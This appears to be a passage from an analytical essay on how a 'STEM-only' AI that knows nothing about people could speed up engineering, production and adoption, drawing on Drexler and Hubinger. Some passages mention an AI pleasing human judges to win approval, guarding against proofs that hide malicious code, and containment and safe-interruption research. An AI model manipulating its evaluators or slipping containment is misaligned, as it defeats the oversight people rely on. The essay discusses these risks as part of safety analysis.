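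Computer simulation can replace some physical tests, but a simulation contains only what its programmers knew to include. Someone simulating penicillin production in 1941 could have left out foaming. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it only has to check that each step follows the rules of logic.

Even so, a checker can confirm only that a proof proves the theorem as stated. People still have to make sure that the stated theorem is the one they meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's proof proved exactly that statement. Engineers rarely have such a precise statement to check against, since no formula defines when a vaccine is safe or a factory is pleasant to work in.

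This weakens the case for restricting AI in the field where a restricted AI would probably do best. In the transit example, the danger is that human judges approve a design because the AI knows how to please them, but a proof checker has no preferences to exploit. The Lean and Mathlib communities also checked an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden malicious code. They could therefore trust the result even though it came from a model that knows a great deal about people. The restriction would add more safety for designs that people have to judge, but those designs are also harder to describe to an AI that knows nothing about people.

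### Which missing knowledge it could supply

The earlier cases involved five kinds of missing knowledge: better versions of a product, redesigned systems, methods of production, uses, and ways of organizing work. These kinds of knowledge differ in how much they depend on people.

A restricted AI should be most useful for improving existing products. Engineers can measure the coal an engine burns per horsepower-hour, the share of sunlight a panel converts or the charge a battery holds, and can set a target without describing the buyer. New materials would still need laboratory tests. Some targets, though, depend on how people use the product. An engineer designing a tractor could have given the AI the distance between rows of corn, but someone first had to notice that farmers were still keeping horses for weeding.

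An AI's help in redesigning a system would depend largely on what it was asked. If manufacturers in the 1890s had asked how to reduce the coal bill, it might have suggested better bearings for the line shafts. If they had asked for the lowest total cost, and supplied the route of every part through the factory and the wages of the people who carried it, the AI might have recommended a motor on every machine and a new layout. It could have reached that answer without psychology, but people had to know that handling and output mattered more than coal.

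Developing a production method takes many experiments but little modeling of people. A restricted AI could have proposed strains of penicillin mold to test, ingredients for the broth and designs for stirred tanks, but the mold would have grown no faster. Von Hippel and Tyre's study of new factory machines suggests another limit. An AI could have used what people in the factory already knew, such as the color of the circuit boards, only if someone had written it down. To avoid problems caused by changes made after the machines arrived, it would have had to predict fairly well what users and engineers would do.

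Uses would be harder for such an AI to supply. Some come from matching a device with a technical problem that engineers have already described. An AI with broad knowledge of physics might have noticed in 1960 that laser light could carry telephone calls if someone could make clearer glass fiber. Other uses depend on what people enjoy or will pay for. An AI could work out that a laser can read tiny pits on a disc without knowing that millions of people would want to listen to music that way. Still other uses emerge only in practice, as when doctors discovered many uses of beta-blockers by treating patients.

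The organization of work depends most on people. In the earlier model of French cotton mills, owners who guessed their layout, power supply and management reached 42% of their potential on average. If a restricted AI had given every owner the right layout and power supply, the average would have risen to 75%, with only management left to guess. The remaining quarter would have depended on pay, discipline and supervision, which the AI could not work out from the dimensions of the machines.

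| Missing knowledge | What technical data could provide | What needs experiments | What needs knowledge of users or workers | How much a restricted AI could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements | Designs that meet a stated target | New materials and long-term wear | Which features matter to buyers | Most |
| Redesigned systems | Layouts and machines that lower a stated cost | How the parts behave together | Which cost to lower, and what workers can do safely | Much, if people ask the right question |
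| Production methods | Plant designs and candidates to test | Most of the search, especially at full scale | Local conditions and later changes by staff | Most, but only as fast as experiments allow |
| Uses | Matches with known technical problems | Unexpected effects, as with drugs | What people will want | Some |
| Organization of work | Floor plans and the timing of machines | Trials with real crews | Pay, supervision, habits and attitudes | Little |

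These verdicts are favorable to a restricted AI where missing knowledge caused most of the delay. The knowledge missing for penicillin, solar panels and electric drive was mostly technical, but all three have an obvious physical measure of success. In a history of retailing, schools or hospitals, far more of the missing knowledge would probably be the kind that a restricted AI lacks.

The AI's discoveries would also have to reach people who could use them. The 17-million-line Riemann proof shows that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still have to work out its ideas, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to doing so. An AI with no model of its readers would probably explain its discoveries poorly. It could send a design file to a machine tool, but human engineers or a more general AI would have to write the manual.

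### Ways around the other delays

Better technology may also shorten some physical and social delays. In *The Bypass Principle* (Drexler, 2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that AI will find ways around many of the obstacles behind these delays. He writes that people underestimate how much AI will change because they see existing obstacles clearly but have trouble imagining routes around them. For example, if AI can do 90% of a job and a human still has to do the rest, each person might get ten times as much done.

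A restricted AI could open some of these routes through better designs, such as drop-in replacements that work with people's existing equipment and habits. In the brick kiln example, the lag was still 12 years even with full knowledge, and ten of those years went to replacing old kilns. If an AI also found a cheap conversion kit that brickworks could install in a quarter of their kilns each year, half would be electric two years after approval, and the lag would fall to four years. An AI that knew nothing about officials or brickmakers could therefore remove 18 of the original 22 years, provided that such a kit is possible. However, drop-in replacements often bring smaller gains, as electric motors did when they only turned the old line shafts.

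Cheaper factories would shorten the time it takes to scale up production. The machine supplier in the earlier example could fill its orders in three years by adding capacity for another 160 machines a year, but most of the new plant would stand idle afterward. If the supplier earns \$60,000 on each machine before paying for the plant, the 480 extra machines built over those three years bring in \$28.8 million, so a new plant is worth building at \$12 million but not at \$48 million. A cheaper plant design could save customers years of waiting even if construction took just as long. Robots that build factories could lower the cost further.

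A third route is to design machines that people can use with less training. Even without knowing how people learn, an AI could design machines with fewer parts to adjust or repair. It would be less able to tell whether a control panel would confuse a tired operator, so human engineers would have to test the panel with operators.

Drexler's own list of routes is broader, and much of it depends on knowledge that a restricted AI would lack.

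| Drexler's route | Knowledge of law or organizations needed | Could a restricted AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Split a job into tasks and automate some of them | Yes, to see how the tasks fit into people's work | With the technical tasks |
| Replace long consultations by having AI systems question many users at once | Yes, and of the users themselves | Hardly |
| Replace inflexible companies with new ones built around AI | Yes | Only by giving newcomers better technology |
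| Design products to satisfy regulations from the start | Some, to interpret the rules | Where people can turn rules into measurable limits |
| Fill in official forms, or move work to places with more suitable laws | Yes | Hardly |
| Prove that software meets its requirements | No, once people have stated the requirements | Yes |
| Design new proteins and molecular devices | No | Yes |
| Suggest and analyze experiments | Little | Yes, within technical fields |

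The route through software looks more plausible now than when Drexler wrote. Proving that a program does exactly what its designers intended was usually too expensive, and he expected AI to lower the cost. Translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days required much the same skill as proving a program correct.

The essay offers little evidence that people will find routes around most other obstacles. On research, it cites a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which scientists worked with an AI model for several days and reported "good to excellent" gains in productivity. These were the scientists' own impressions, not measurements of their output. The essay's argument is also difficult to test, because failing to find a route doesn't show that none exists.

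Some earlier cases only partly support Drexler. Better French cotton mills replaced badly run ones, which is the kind of change he describes, but this took more than thirty years. Getting around one obstacle can also lead to another. Data center companies that generate their own power to avoid waiting for the grid have to wait for gas turbines instead, although that wait may be shorter.

Physical delays therefore do not seem fixed. A restricted AI might shorten many of them by finding cheaper plants and products that fit existing equipment. It would do less about social delays, except where a better design makes a social change unnecessary.

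### Whether the remaining social delay would be useful

Some people would count slow social change as an advantage of a restricted AI. Such an AI could produce better designs quickly while leaving workers, companies and governments time to decide what to do with them. Regulators could study one version of a product before the next arrived, and workers could retrain before their jobs disappeared. Bad decisions would also be easier to reverse while few people depended on them. Even Drexler, who expects AI to avoid many obstacles, warns that "obstacles to achievement have also blocked folly."

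Delay can also cause large losses. In Ahuja and colleagues' model, the extra vaccine factories that governments did not build in 2020 would have been worth about \$1.1 trillion to the world. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, each year of delay means 1,000 more deaths.

Whether the delay is justified depends on the harm it might prevent. Suppose the drug has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed, and another year of study would reveal the fault half the time. On average, the delay would save 250 lives and lose about 1,000, so it would not be worthwhile. If the fault would kill 100,000 people, the delay would save 2,500 lives and be well justified. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the possible harm is large or hard to reverse, and there is a reasonable chance of discovering it in time.

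By that standard, some of the social delays described earlier are far more valuable than others. California learns something when it waits for evidence that Waymo's cars can recognize a closed lane, but nobody learns much when a drug company spends months on studies the FDA never required, or when air traffic controllers keep using equipment that everyone knows is outdated. Leaving social delay in place would preserve both kinds. Deliberately removing the pointless delays would be better, but that takes knowledge of institutions, which a restricted AI lacks.

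Slow adoption also gives little protection against technologies that can do harm before many people use them. A new crop or factory layout affects national output only after it is widely adopted, but one laboratory might be enough to make a dangerous pathogen. A restricted AI that was good at biology could shorten the time needed to develop either the crop or the pathogen. It would therefore need limits on which technical problems it could solve, as well as on what it knew about people.

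A restricted AI would exist alongside the general models that companies and governments already have, which can draft regulations, train staff and advise managers. Those models might shorten social delays even if the restricted AI did not. The argument that a restricted AI gives society more time therefore holds only if people also limit how they use general AI, or if institutions are slow for reasons that no AI can change.

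Hubinger worries that in that time a STEM AI would advance technology without advancing alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. It could design better chips, for example, which would make it cheaper to train a powerful general AI, but it could not help make that AI safe. He says this sets it apart from the other ten proposals he reviews, because its safety comes from never thinking about people, and alignment work requires thinking about them.

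Differences between industries could make this worse. Data centers are growing so fast that a better chip would come into use far sooner than a better power station. The social delays that gave hospitals and schools time to adapt might barely slow the development of general AI.

Such an AI might help with alignment more than Hubinger suggests. Kumar and Garrabrant list several lines of safety research that don't require modeling people, including containing an AI, limiting its side effects and designing it so that people can safely interrupt it. Parts of this work are mathematical, so an AI that can prove difficult theorems might help. But it would then be reasoning about AI systems, possibly including ones like itself, and its developers had meant to keep that subject outside the sandbox.

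Hubinger suggests that the wealth and power from a STEM AI could give its owners a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning other systems. They would have to use that lead for safety instead of building a general AI sooner, and they would hold a great deal of power. They could also direct the STEM AI toward technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Hubinger considers it quite unclear whether that would be possible or would help.
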